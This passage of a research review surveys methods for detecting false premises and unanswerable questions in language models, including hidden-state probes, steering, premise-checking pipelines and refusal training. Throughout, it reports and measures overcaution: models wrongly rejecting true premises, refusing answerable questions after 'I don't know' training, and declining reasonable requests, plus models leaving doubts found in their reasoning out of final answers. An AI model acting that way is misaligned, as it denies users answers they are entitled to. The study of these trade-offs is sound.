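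Trained classifiers did slightly better than the directions on the dataset they were trained on. But on unfamiliar datasets, the share of unanswerable questions caught fell by an average of 30.2% for the classifiers, compared with 7.4% for the directions. The best cutoff score varied between datasets, so a developer would need some labelled questions from each new dataset to set it.

The same directions worked less well on false premises. On CREPE's forum questions, the F1 score was 59% to 62% with a cutoff chosen for CREPE, and 36% to 46% with the original cutoff. The model evidently represents a question with a false premise somewhat differently from one that a passage fails to answer.

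### What Wagner found on two kinds of question

Wagner trained probes on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and compared them with simpler signals on SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions and on CREPE's forum questions. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the models. "Words alone" is a classifier that uses only how often each word appears in a question, without a language model.

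| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer, with a trained classifier | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Words alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Trained probe | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference of means | – | 0.74–0.78 |
| Probe trained on SelfAware | – | 0.65–0.70 |

The probes score almost perfectly on SelfAware, but a baseline that uses only the words in the question reaches 0.87. SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and cover different subjects, so a probe can score well by recognising philosophical or speculative language. Recognising such language wouldn't help with "When did Zuckerberg start Google?", which has the same form as the valid question "When did Zuckerberg start Facebook?"

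CREPE is a fairer test because both kinds of question come from the same Reddit forum and similar dates. Wagner used 500 of each kind and limited their length to 300 characters. Words alone score only 0.59, while differences of means score 0.74 to 0.78, so the gap must come from something else that the model has computed. The hidden states might reflect a judgement that the premise is false, but they might also reflect how unusual the question is or how much its writer seems to know about the subject.

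The signal on CREPE is useful but moderate. An AUROC of 0.78 means that in about one in five pairs of a sound question and a false-premise question, the sound one is scored as more likely to have a false premise. Asking the model directly whether the premise was false scored 0.64 to 0.67 on four models and 0.43 on the fifth. The models' answers therefore don't reflect some of the information that a probe can recover.

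On CREPE, answer confidence detected false premises little better than guessing because the models answered false-premise questions about as confidently as sound ones. Yuan and colleagues found that uncertainty distinguished wrong from right answers to false-premise questions, with an AUROC above 0.9 on Llama-2 13B, but they didn't compare those questions with sound ones. Their best uncertainty score also required knowing which answers were correct, because it grouped those answers together.

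Wagner's SelfAware results help explain why confidence is the wrong signal. In Gemma 2 2B, average confidence, in standardised units, separated questions the model answered correctly (0.77) from those it answered wrongly (−0.23) and those that had no answer (−0.05). The probe's average scores instead separated answerable questions, whether the model answered them correctly (0.90) or wrongly (0.86), from unanswerable ones (−0.90). A low-confidence cutoff can therefore catch some wrong answers but does little to catch flawed questions.

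Some of what the probes detect carries over between quite different questions, which suggests a weak shared signal. The probes trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE without any CREPE training. In a separate test on Gemma 2 2B, a SelfAware probe scored 0.76 at separating questions about invented countries from questions about real ones, and a probe trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware.

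### Checking premises only when the probe fires

A moderate signal can still help decide when to ask the model to check a premise. The instruction to challenge false assumptions had led models to dispute many sound questions, so Wagner added it only when a probe flagged a question as suspicious and used the ordinary prompt otherwise. At the chosen cutoff, 35% of questions received the instruction.

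The probe hadn't trained on any of the test questions. The last column applies the results to chatbot use in which 13% of questions have false premises.

| Model | When the model received the challenge prompt | False premises challenged | Sound questions challenged | Justified challenges at a 13% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Always | 74% | 57% | 16% |
| | At random | 26% | 20% | 16% |
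| | When the probe fired | 42% | 14% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Always | 76% | 78% | 13% |
| | At random | 27% | 27% | 13% |
| | When the probe fired | 41% | 16% | 28% |

Choosing questions at random gave no better precision than challenging everywhere, so the improvement came from the probe's information, not just from issuing fewer challenges. Wagner says the probe "roughly triples challenge precision" on Llama, but the published rates show a smaller gain. In the test, where half the questions had false premises, the share of justified challenges rose from 56% to 75%. If 13% of questions had false premises, it would roughly double, from 16% to 31%.

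Out of 1,000 ordinary questions, the probe-based system would challenge about 55 of the 130 with false premises and 122 of the 870 with sound premises. Always using the prompt would produce far more needless challenges, roughly 496, but users of the probe-based system would still see about two needless challenges for every justified one. The probe-based system would also miss 75 false premises, 41 more than always using the prompt.

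The probe takes little compute. Wagner ran all the experiments on one laptop, which took 15 to 30 minutes to process 1,000 questions with the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. But a developer needs access to the model's hidden states, so the probe won't work with models available only through an ordinary text interface. The probe also gives just one score for the whole question. It doesn't identify the false premise or supply the correct fact, so the model or an outside source still has to do both.

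### Setting a limit on missed false premises

Some applications may need a firm limit on how often the model answers a false-premise question. Wagner tested a system that answers only when the probe's score is on the safe side of a cutoff, with the aim of answering no more than 15% of false-premise questions:

1. Train the probe on one part of the CREPE sample.
2. Choose a cutoff on a second part, then fix it.
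3. On a third part, count how many false-premise questions get past the cutoff. Use that count to calculate an upper limit on the true rate with 95% confidence.
4. Certify the cutoff if the upper limit is no more than 15%, and measure its performance on a fourth part.

For Qwen2.5-7B, 5 of 77 false-premise questions (6.5%) got through in step 3. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13.2%. This is still below 15%, so the cutoff passed.

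| Model | Upper limit | Certified? | False-premise questions answered in the final test | Sound questions answered in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | Yes | 6.6% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.2% | Yes | 8.8% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.2% | Yes | 8.8% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | Yes | 7.7% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18.0% | No | 6.6% | 27% |

The limit is achievable, but the certified systems answered at most a quarter of sound questions. If 13% of all questions had false premises, the cutoff would lower that share to about 4% of the questions Llama answered, but Llama would also withhold answers to three out of four sound questions. It might be better to run a web search for the withheld questions than to refuse them.

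Certification also depended on how Wagner divided the questions. When he repeated the procedure with 100 random divisions for each of four models, it produced a certificate only 45 to 55 times per model. These certificates were reliable, with at most 4% of them followed by a rate above 15% in the final test. The guarantee holds only for questions like those in the sample, so a developer would have to repeat the procedure for another kind of user or subject.

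On SelfAware, Wagner also required the system to at least halve its wrong answers to answerable questions while answering no more than 15% of unanswerable ones. With separate cutoffs for the probe and for answer confidence, Llama-3.1-8B met both limits and still gave 75% of its correct answers, compared with 31% with confidence alone. Those percentages are based on only 16 correct answers in the final test, and the word cues in SelfAware make the probe's task easier than it would be on real false premises.

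### Steering the model towards abstention

Instead of using a direction only for detection, researchers can add it to the hidden state while the model runs, a technique known as steering:

new hidden state = h + α × v / ‖v‖

α sets the strength of the push, and a negative value pushes in the opposite direction. With α = 2, Lavi and colleagues' models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. With α = −2, they abstained on 19.4% of unanswerable questions and 2.0% of answerable ones. The direction affects abstention, but a strong push applied to every question makes the model refuse almost everything. Steering can also weaken a model's general abilities, as it did to Qwen's in the experiment with false premises inside routine tasks.

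In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that the direction that best detects a property was not the best one for steering in three recent models. They compared directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of a plain difference of means. A probe can use anything correlated with the property, including features that have little effect on the model's answers.

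Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models towards saying they didn't know, using 4,000 questions about specific facts. They called a wrong answer "confident" if the model repeated it in at least four of five further attempts, and "uncertain" if it did so in at most two. The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the abstention rate.

| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Correct answers |
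|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +44 | +5 | +7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +30 | +4 | +3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +18 | +2 | +1 |

Steering turned many uncertain errors into abstentions but barely affected confident ones. This suggests it may not help much with false-premise questions, because Wagner's models answered those about as confidently as sound ones. The comparison is indirect because the steering experiment included no false-premise questions.

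Steering the model only on questions that a probe flagged gave mixed results. On Llama, this reduced the added abstentions on correctly answered questions from 7 points to 2, but lost about a third of the gain on uncertain errors. The method passed the researchers' preset test only on Qwen, while a much simpler flag, based on the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer, passed only on Llama.

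### Does the model use the signal?

A probe can find information that has no effect on what the model writes. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) gave Minerva-7B 125 prompts built around false claims. The model answered 29 of them wrongly, and in 25 of those cases the researchers could read the true answer from its internal activity. But a question about Google might activate Larry Page's name whether or not it also mentions Zuckerberg, so finding the right name inside the model doesn't show that the model has detected a conflict with the prompt.

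Removing a signal tests more directly whether the model uses it. Slobodkin and colleagues erased the information that let a linear probe separate answerable from unanswerable questions, then had Flan-UL2 reply as usual. Its F1 score for recognising unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. The share of answerable questions it got exactly right also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the erasure did some wider damage. But the larger drop on unanswerable questions suggests that the model had been using the signal.

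For false premises, the evidence is weaker. Wagner didn't alter the hidden states, and Lavi and colleagues' steering tests used questions about passages. FAITH did intervene on false-premise questions, but it suppressed heads that passed on the false item, not a signal that the item is false. A direct test would erase the difference-of-means direction found on CREPE, then measure whether the model corrects fewer false premises in FalseQA while still answering the paired true-premise questions. If corrections didn't fall, the model probably doesn't use that direction, even though a probe can read it.

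Whether a model's internal signal of a false premise affects its reply matters more for steering than for detection. A probe used to trigger a search only has to predict false premises, so it can work even if the signal has no effect on the reply. Steering works only if changing the signal changes the reply.

Further training can also change the signal, although Pandey's preference training barely did. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a large change in a model fine-tuned on prompts that presented false facts inside a special tag. Before this training, a measure of falsity read from the model's hidden states averaged 0.534 for false facts in the tag and 0.007 for true ones. Afterwards, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010. The model may have stopped treating the tagged facts as false, or it may have begun to represent falsity in a way the measure couldn't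 detect. Either way, developers who rely on a probe should retest it whenever the model changes.

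## True premises wrongly rejected

Most questions have true premises, so a method that catches more false ones can still make a system worse if it also challenges true ones. Several of the methods described so far do this, but their developers tested them on different questions and often on false premises alone. Wang and colleagues, who estimated the base rate at 13%, compared nine methods with plain answering on the same set of true-premise and false-premise questions. In almost every setting, the methods that did better on false-premise questions did worse on true-premise ones.

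### Nine methods against plain answering

The questions came from Cancer-Myth, CREPE, (QA)² and Syn-(QA)². The five models were Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma 4 E4B, which are open models of around 8 billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash, a larger commercial model. Most methods ran in three settings: with no documents, with the four most relevant passages, and with every passage collected for the question. Gemini could also search the web.

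The nine methods fall into these groups:

- **Looking for errors.** One prompt tells the model to find any errors before it answers. Another asks whether the question contains a false assumption, and the answer determines which prompt the model receives next.
- **Extracting and checking premises.** These are the basic pipeline, PreWoMe, and Wang and Blanco's method of first turning the question into a statement.
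- **Optimised prompts.** A program called GEPA rewrites the prompt to raise its score, using either false-premise questions alone or both kinds.
- **Changing the model.** These are fine-tuning and FAITH, which suppresses attention heads.

The table shows results for three approaches on Syn-(QA)² without documents. In each cell, the first figure is the share of false-premise questions that got a good correction (a grade of 4 or 5), and the second is the share of true-premise questions that the model wrongly rejected (a grade of 1).

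| Model | Plain answering | Extract and check | Ask if any assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% / 8% | 93% / 26% | 88% / 45% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60% / 31% | 85% / 91% | 90% / 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% / 36% | 84% / 62% | 90% / 99% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 44% / 21% | 81% / 56% | 92% / 99% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 65% / 53% | 73% / 84% | 84% / 98% |

Both methods corrected more false premises than plain answering on every model, but they also rejected more true ones. When asked whether a question contained a false assumption, the four small models answered yes almost every time.

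Plain answering also produced many false alarms on Syn-(QA)², probably because its questions are about obscure facts that small models don't know. On Cancer-Myth and CREPE, no model that answered plainly without documents rejected more than 2% of the true-premise questions.

### Fine-tuning, FAITH and optimised prompts

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned only Qwen2.5-7B, following the method of Hu and colleagues. Cancer-Myth has no reference answers for its true-premise questions, so that training set used school science questions from ARC-DA instead. The training therefore did nothing to discourage the model from rejecting true-premise questions about cancer, and it rejected all of them in the test. Without documents, it missed 6% of the false premises, down from 95% before training. When it received all the passages, it missed 82% and still rejected every true-premise question, so it had not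 learned to judge premises.

CREPE supplied both true-premise and false-premise questions, and the model trained on it wrongly rejected fewer of the true-premise ones, only 4%. But the share of its answers to false-premise questions that got full marks fell from 20% to 13%.

FAITH performed much like plain answering. The largest change came on Syn-(QA)², where Llama-3-8B missed 24% of the false premises instead of 33% but rejected 40% of the true-premise questions instead of 31%. This is a weak test of the idea, because the researchers reused heads that Yuan and colleagues had located in older models, and a head in the same position in another model may not have the same function.

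GEPA starts from a plain prompt. A language model reads the graded replies and suggests changes to the prompt, and the program keeps the best versions and repeats the process. Wang and colleagues allowed up to 500 calls and tested the resulting prompts on Gemini and Gemma. When they optimised Gemini's prompt on false-premise cancer questions alone, Gemini missed only 1% of the false premises, but its replies to 75% of the true-premise questions got a grade of 1 or 2. When they optimised the prompt on both kinds of question, Gemini missed 49% of the false premises, down from 69% with the plain prompt, and its replies to only 3% of the true-premise questions got a 1 or 2.

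This was the best compromise in the study, but it didn't carry over to every test set. On Syn-(QA)², the prompt optimised on both kinds cut Gemini's misses from 24% to 6% but raised its wrong rejections from 8% to 28%.

### Over-refusal after training on "I don't know"

A similar problem affects refusal-aware tuning, which trains a model to decline questions it can't answer. Developers usually have the model attempt each training question, replace its wrong answers with "I don't know", and fine-tune it on the result. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2025) reports that this lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 45% to 29%, and on Natural Questions from 25% to 16%. In one example, a model that had correctly placed O'Hare airport in Chicago replied "I don't know" after training.

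They give two causes. The first is that similar questions can have opposite training targets. A model may correctly answer where O'Hare is but not where Chicago Rockford airport is, yet its hidden states for the two questions are nearly the same. Training it to refuse the Rockford question then makes it more likely to refuse the O'Hare question. The same could happen with "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" and "When did Zuckerberg start Facebook?", so preference training needs balanced pairs.

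The second cause is that the training targets become outdated. Fine-tuning can help a model answer questions it used to get wrong, but its targets for those questions are still refusals. In one experiment, after Llama-3-8B was trained on questions it already answered well, its accuracy improved on 69% of the questions it had been more likely to get wrong than right.

Their remedy, CRaFT, chooses the training examples in four steps:

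1. Measure how often the model answers each question correctly and how certain it is.
2. Train a copy of the model briefly on the questions it knows best, then measure again.
3. Discard the wrongly answered questions on which the copy did no worse.
4. Of the rest, keep the correct answers with the highest certainty, and assign "I don't know" to the wrongly answered questions with the lowest.

CRaFT reduced wrong answers more clearly than it reduced over-refusal. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, Llama-3-8B answered 63.9% correctly and 21.6% incorrectly after ordinary refusal training, compared with 53.3% correctly and 9.6% incorrectly after CRaFT. CRaFT gave fewer correct answers than ordinary refusal training in seven of the eight comparisons.

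It scored higher overall because of how the researchers weighted errors. They multiplied the number of wrong answers by the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers, then subtracted the result from the number of right answers. For Llama-3-8B on MMLU, that ratio is 2, so avoiding one error makes up for losing two correct answers. That weighting may suit some applications, but a user who mostly wants answers would be better off with the ordinary method.

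### Weighting scores by the base rate

Wang and colleagues estimated how often real questions have false premises by sampling messages ending in a question mark from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. One researcher labelled messages until 100 had a clear label, and a second person then labelled those. About 13% had a false premise.

The estimate is rough. With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%. The two sets of labels agreed on 85% of the questions, so there were about as many disagreements as false premises. The researcher also discarded messages that required specialist knowledge to judge, which may have included some of the questions where mistakes are common.

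The researchers then combined the average grades for false-premise questions (V_F) and true-premise questions (V_T):

weighted score = 0.13 × V_F + 0.87 × V_T

The table applies this to Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth without documents, using averages calculated from the published grade percentages. The last column shows the share of questions that would need to have false premises for each method to match plain answering.

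| Method | V_F | V_T | Weighted score | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answering | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 | – |
| Prompt optimised on both kinds | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 | 12% |
| Prompt to look for errors first | 3.16 | 3.90 | 3.80 | 53% |
| Extract and check | 3.30 | 3.87 | 3.80 | 50% |
| PreWoMe | 4.52 | 3.64 | 3.75 | 37% |
| Question turned into a statement | 4.37 | 3.47 | 3.59 | 41% |
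| Prompt optimised on false premises only | 4.90 | 2.56 | 2.86 | 47% |
| Ask if any assumption is false | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 | 60% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that plain answering is the best method under this score and asking whether any assumption is false is the worst. On these cancer questions, the prompt optimised on both kinds ties with plain answering, and every other method matches it only if the base rate is at least 37%. That is well above the plausible range for ordinary chatbot use, so the uncertainty in the 13% estimate hardly matters here.

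One exception is Syn-(QA)² without documents, where Gemma scores about 3.7 with PreWoMe and 3.1 with plain answering. Plain answering does badly there because more than half of Gemma's replies to true-premise questions neither answered nor rejected the question.

Two features of the score also affect the ranking. It penalizes missing a false premise the same as rejecting a true one, and it probably overrates plain answering, because a confident wrong answer to a sound question can get a 5.

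### The fact-checking step

Wang and colleagues tested the fact-checking step separately to find the source of the false alarms. They gave each checker correctly extracted premises, so any mistakes came from fact-checking, not extraction.

| Checker | Evidence | Syn-(QA)²: false rejected | Syn-(QA)²: true accepted | Cancer-Myth: false rejected | Cancer-Myth: true accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
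| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 92.3% | 74.0% | 93% | 32.8% |
| | Four passages | 95.0% | 67.7% | 95% | 26.7% |
| | All passages | 95.0% | 66.0% | 98% | 25.0% |
| | Web search | 93.7% | 76.3% | 96% | 31.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.0% | 22.7% | 97% | 22.4% |
| | Four passages | 95.0% | 44.3% | 94% | 42.2% |
| | All passages | 99.0% | 12.7% | 100% | 16.4% |

Llama-3-8B rejects nearly every premise when given all passages, so its high scores on false premises are weak evidence that it can tell false premises from true ones. Giving it four passages instead roughly doubled the share of true premises it accepted, perhaps because the full set included too much irrelevant text.

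Gemini did best with a web search or with no documents. Letting it reason before giving a verdict didn't help, and when Gemini was given four passages, reasoning reduced the share of true premises it accepted on Syn-(QA)² from 67.7% to 53.0%.

Every checker accepted fewer than half of the true cancer premises. A version of Llama 3 trained for medicine accepted at most 33%. Some of these rejections may be reasonable, because one of the researchers wrote out the premises of the true-premise questions without separately checking whether each was medically correct. In one question, an oncologist has advised a pregnant woman with breast cancer to end the pregnancy. The researcher wrote the premise as a claim that doctors recommend this as part of breast cancer treatment, which is doubtful as a general statement. The figures for Syn-(QA)² are therefore better evidence of how often checkers wrongly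 reject true premises.

### From error rates to needless corrections

Suppose 1,000 people each ask a question with one premise, and 130 of those premises are false. If Gemini checked them with a web search and made errors at the Syn-(QA)² rates, the expected numbers would be:

- justified challenges: 130 × 0.937 ≈ 122
- needless challenges: 870 × (1 − 0.763) ≈ 206

Only 37% of the challenges would go to people who had made a mistake.

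Most questions have more than one premise, which makes needless challenges more common. If a sound question has three premises and the checker's errors are independent, the checker has a 0.763³, or 44%, chance of accepting all three, so the system would wrongly challenge 56% of such questions. Llama-3-8B with four passages would accept only 9% of them. Errors on premises of the same question are probably related, because a checker that lacks information about a subject may reject every premise about it, so the true acceptance rates would be somewhat higher.

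The full pipeline's results fit the single-premise calculation. With web search, Gemini wrongly rejected 23% of the true-premise questions in Syn-(QA)², close to the 23.7% of true premises it rejected when tested as a checker.

But Gemini corrects many false premises without the pipeline, so the calculation doesn't show how much the pipeline adds. Answering directly with web search, Gemini gave good corrections to 89% of the false-premise questions in Syn-(QA)², and the pipeline raised this to 93%. Among the 1,000 questions, using the pipeline would give about 5 more people a correction they needed and challenge a true premise for about 120 more.

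### Why checking adds false alarms

Models that are not told to look for errors usually don't challenge sound questions, as long as they can tell that the premises are true. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested this with requests for recommendations of films, books, news, products and local businesses. Each prompt included a record of the user's history and the available items. A language model wrote a sound request that the record could support, then changed it to add one flaw. For example, one user asks whether a restaurant will be open for breakfast on Sunday. In the flawed version, the user says it is closed on Sundays, although the record shows that it opens at 7:00.

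On 400 such pairs, 11 models wrongly challenged an average of 0.55% of the sound requests and caught 49.45% of the flawed ones. If 130 of 1,000 requests were flawed, a model with these average rates would challenge about 64 of the flawed requests and 5 of the sound ones. It would miss 66 flawed requests, but 93% of its challenges would be justified.

Some of the difference from Wang and colleagues' results comes from the task. *RPCBench* includes the facts needed to judge each request in the prompt, whereas a checker working on Syn-(QA)² has to remember or find them. Many of the flawed requests in *RPCBench* also lack details or ask for something the system can't do, rather than containing false premises. In the full set, models caught 63% of the requests that contradicted themselves or the record, but only 10% of those that lacked necessary information.

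Models also tend to leave doubts out of their final answers. In the seven models whose reasoning was available, the final answer omitted the flaw in 27% of the cases where the reasoning had identified it. This tendency leaves some false premises uncorrected, but it may also prevent models from wrongly rejecting true ones.

A fact-checking step requires the model to judge every premise true or false, including those it can't confirm and would otherwise be reluctant to judge.

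The choice of checker can greatly affect how often true premises are wrongly rejected. With all passages available on Syn-(QA)², Wang and colleagues' basic pipeline wrongly rejected 30% of the true-premise questions when Gemini checked the premises. Replacing Gemini with MiniCheck, a small model that judges claims against documents, raised this to 76%. The share of false-premise questions that got a good correction barely changed, from 95% to 94%. Gemini extracted the premises and wrote the answers in both cases, so the extra wrong rejections must have come from the checker.

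Adding a third verdict for unconfirmed premises should therefore help more than improving extraction. Checking only the questions that a probe flags could also help.

Developers also need to choose their sound test questions carefully. Hu and colleagues' best model with data replay flagged only 1.4% of ordinary science questions, but about 12% of the true-premise questions that FalseQA pairs with its false-premise ones. *RPCBench* also used matched pairs, which makes its low false-alarm rate more convincing, although its sound requests were unusually clean because a second model had removed unclear or unnatural ones.

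### When a challenge is worth making

One reply to these findings is that medicine is different, because patients may hold false beliefs more often than ordinary chatbot users and a missed false belief can do serious harm. Wang and colleagues accept that false beliefs may be more common among patients and call for separate base rates for fields such as medicine and law. Models may also be least likely to correct the people who most need it. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* cites a 2024 study of health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when users presupposed them more strongly.

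Whether this justifies more challenges depends on the relative costs, as it did when setting a reward for challenges in reinforcement learning. Let a needless challenge cost 1 and a missed false premise cost L. If the premise has a probability q of being false, and a challenge always fixes the mistake, challenging costs 1 − q on average and not challenging costs q × L. Challenging is therefore the better choice when:

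q > 1 / (1 + L)

If a miss is four times as bad as a needless challenge, for example, a 20% chance of a false premise is enough.

After a checker rejects a premise, the probability that it is false is:

q = π × r / (π × r + (1 − π) × f)

Here π is the base rate of false premises, r is the share of false premises the checker rejects, and f is the share of true ones it rejects. For Gemini with web search on cancer premises, r is 0.96 and f is 0.69. At a base rate of 13%, a rejection raises the probability that the premise is false only to 17%, so a challenge is worthwhile if missing a false premise is at least 4.8 times as harmful as challenging a true one. At a base rate of 30%, a rejection raises the probability to 37%, and the threshold falls to 1.7 times.

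The checker's acceptances are more informative than its rejections. Because it accepts so few premises, at the 13% base rate an accepted premise has only about a 2% chance of being false. If a miss were ten times as bad as a needless challenge, the better policy without a checker, under the formula, would be to challenge every premise. The checker would then be useful mainly for identifying premises to leave alone.

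A developer deciding whether to add a method should compare it with plain answering, which already catches some false premises. The next table makes this comparison for Gemini 3 Flash, with figures calculated from the published grades. The middle columns assume 1,000 questions, of which 13% have false premises. The last two columns show how many times as bad a miss must be as a needless challenge for the method to be worth adding.

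| Method | Test set | Extra good corrections | Extra needless challenges | Cost ratio needed at 13% | Cost ratio needed at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimised on both kinds | Cancer-Myth | 27 | 26 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| PreWoMe | Cancer-Myth | 77 | 331 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| Extract and check | Cancer-Myth | 36 | 278 | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Extract and check, with web search | Syn-(QA)² | 5 | 122 | 23 | 8 |

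The argument from medicine is therefore somewhat persuasive. A patient who believes her lymphoma is untreatable might forgo treatment that could cure her, which could easily be more than four times as bad as an unnecessary correction. By that reasoning, even PreWoMe could be worth using for cancer questions, although it challenges about 38% of questions with true premises.

Two things weaken this conclusion. First, Cancer-Myth probably overstates how often plain answering would fail real patients. Any added method would then have fewer mistakes to catch, so a missed false premise would have to be even more harmful, relative to a needless challenge, to justify using it. Second, a needless challenge can also be very harmful in medicine. Telling the pregnant woman's family that her oncologist is wrong could damage their trust in good advice or delay her treatment. No one has measured either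 harm, and how often medical questions contain false premises is also unknown.

A milder response could reduce the harm from false alarms. Suppose missing a false premise does four times as much harm as flatly challenging a true one. A flat challenge would then be better than saying nothing only if the probability of a false premise exceeded 20%. For a remark such as "I couldn't confirm this, so please check with your doctor", the threshold would be about 9% if the remark did a fifth as much harm as a flat challenge when the premise was true and prevented half the harm when it was false.

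## Transfer to new domains and new kinds of premise

Users ask about far more subjects than any training set covers, so a method that corrects false premises in one subject is much more useful if it also works in others. Researchers have tested this kind of transfer with false premises about drug names, dates, and objects in images.

### Habit, knowledge and surface cues

Training could give a model a general habit of checking premises before it answers, or the model may instead learn surface cues, such as phrasing that was common in the training questions. To apply the general habit to a new subject, the model also needs to know the facts required to judge each premise.

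A simple calculation shows what each of these predicts. Let k be the share of premises the model has the facts to judge, and suppose it always judges those correctly. Let g be the chance that it challenges a premise it can't judge. Then:

recall = k + (1 − k) × g

false-alarm rate = (1 − k) × g

The table uses invented values. In the last row, the model challenges any question that contains a certain phrasing, which occurs in 80% of each kind of question.

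| Situation | k | g | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training subject | 90% | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| New subject, same habit, fewer facts | 40% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| New subject, model rarely challenges when unsure | 40% | 10% | 46% | 6% |
| New subject, model always challenges when unsure | 40% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| New subject, model relies on a cue | – | – | 80% | 80% |

If the habit transfers without the knowledge, the model misses more false premises and also challenges more true ones. High recall alone is therefore weak evidence of judgement in a new subject. The difference between recall and the false-alarm rate is more informative, because it equals k whatever the value of g and is zero for a model that relies on a cue equally common in questions with true and false premises.

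### From common drugs to cancer drugs, singers and places

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested transfer in *When helpfulness backfires* using pairs of names for the same thing. They asked models to write a persuasive letter saying that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic version instead. The request makes no sense because both names refer to the same drug, as Tylenol and acetaminophen do. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 had matched such names almost perfectly in earlier tests, yet they wrote the letter for all 50 drugs.

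The models did better when the prompt allowed them to refuse and told them to recall the facts first. GPT-4o and GPT-4 then refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason. Llama-3-8B refused without giving the right reason in 33 cases, up from 1.

Chen and colleagues used good refusals from the GPT models to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B. Their 300 training examples covered 50 drugs, with requests to switch in either direction and a reply from each of three models. They then tested the fine-tuned models, without the special prompt, on 100 requests about cancer drugs that weren't in the training data.

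| Model | Requests refused | Refused with the right reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% → 100% | 5% → 79% |
| Llama-3-8B | 30% → 99% | 0% → 70% |

They report similar results for singers, writers and places that have two names, but the main text doesn't give the rates.

The models' correct explanations for refusing are the best evidence that more than a cue transferred, because a model has to recognise that two names refer to the same thing to explain what is wrong. The refusals alone are weaker evidence, since every training example was a request to refuse and a model could have learned to refuse to write any letter urging people to switch from one thing to another. Training and testing covered different subjects but the same kind of error, so the results don't show whether the models would notice a different kind, such as the claim that Zuckerberg started Google.

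To check for over-flagging, the researchers wrote 20 reasonable requests based on ten real drug recalls, five real government announcements and five hypothetical cancelled events. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini met 15 of them and the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B met 12. Refusing a quarter or more of reasonable requests is a substantial drawback, and the researchers acknowledge that the original models refused less often. They still say that fine-tuning did not lead to over-rejection, partly because the models always explained that the request might be unrealistic. With only 20 requests, the true refusal rates could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47% for GPT-4o-mini and from 22% to 61% for Llama-3-8B.

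The models' scores on ten general and medical tests hardly changed. Most of those tests use ordinary exam questions, unlike the letters in the training data, so they wouldn't reveal a tendency to refuse such letters. A better check would use the same letter with two different drugs, one of which has a documented side effect that the other lacks.

### From dates to other subjects

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to reply "No Answer" to unanswerable questions about dates. Some of these questions contain false premises. When asked who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967, GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, but she had divorced in 1965 and the dataset lists Fabre as her husband only from 1968. Each training question came with a passage, so the model could check the dates without relying on memory.

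The researchers then tested the models on three datasets that don't focus on dates. SQuAD contains questions about a passage, MMLU contains exam questions, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and the second is the number of answerable questions on which it abstained. All the trained models in the table used the easier version of the date questions.

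| Model | Training | SQuAD | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 83% / 1,047 | 8% / 103 | 15% / 267 |
| | Fine-tuning | 69% / 665 | 12% / 133 | 18% / 161 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 1% / 4 | 3% / 1 | 2% / 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 13% / 19 | 7% / 60 | 3% / 44 |
| | Fine-tuning | 69% / 330 | 17% / 92 | 14% / 134 |

Fine-tuning helped the larger model most on SQuAD, where it abstained on 869 more unanswerable questions and 311 more answerable ones. SQuAD is also the test most like the training data. The model may have learned to respond to that format, or it may have done better because the passage contained the facts it needed. On MMLU and HellaSwag, the fine-tuned model still answered more than 80% of the unanswerable questions.

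Zhou and colleagues write that both models consistently abstained on more unanswerable questions after this fine-tuning, but the smaller model's abstention rate on SQuAD fell from 83% to 69%. Fine-tuning on the harder date questions transferred less well. It left the larger model's results on MMLU and HellaSwag almost unchanged and reduced the smaller model's correct abstentions on all three tests.

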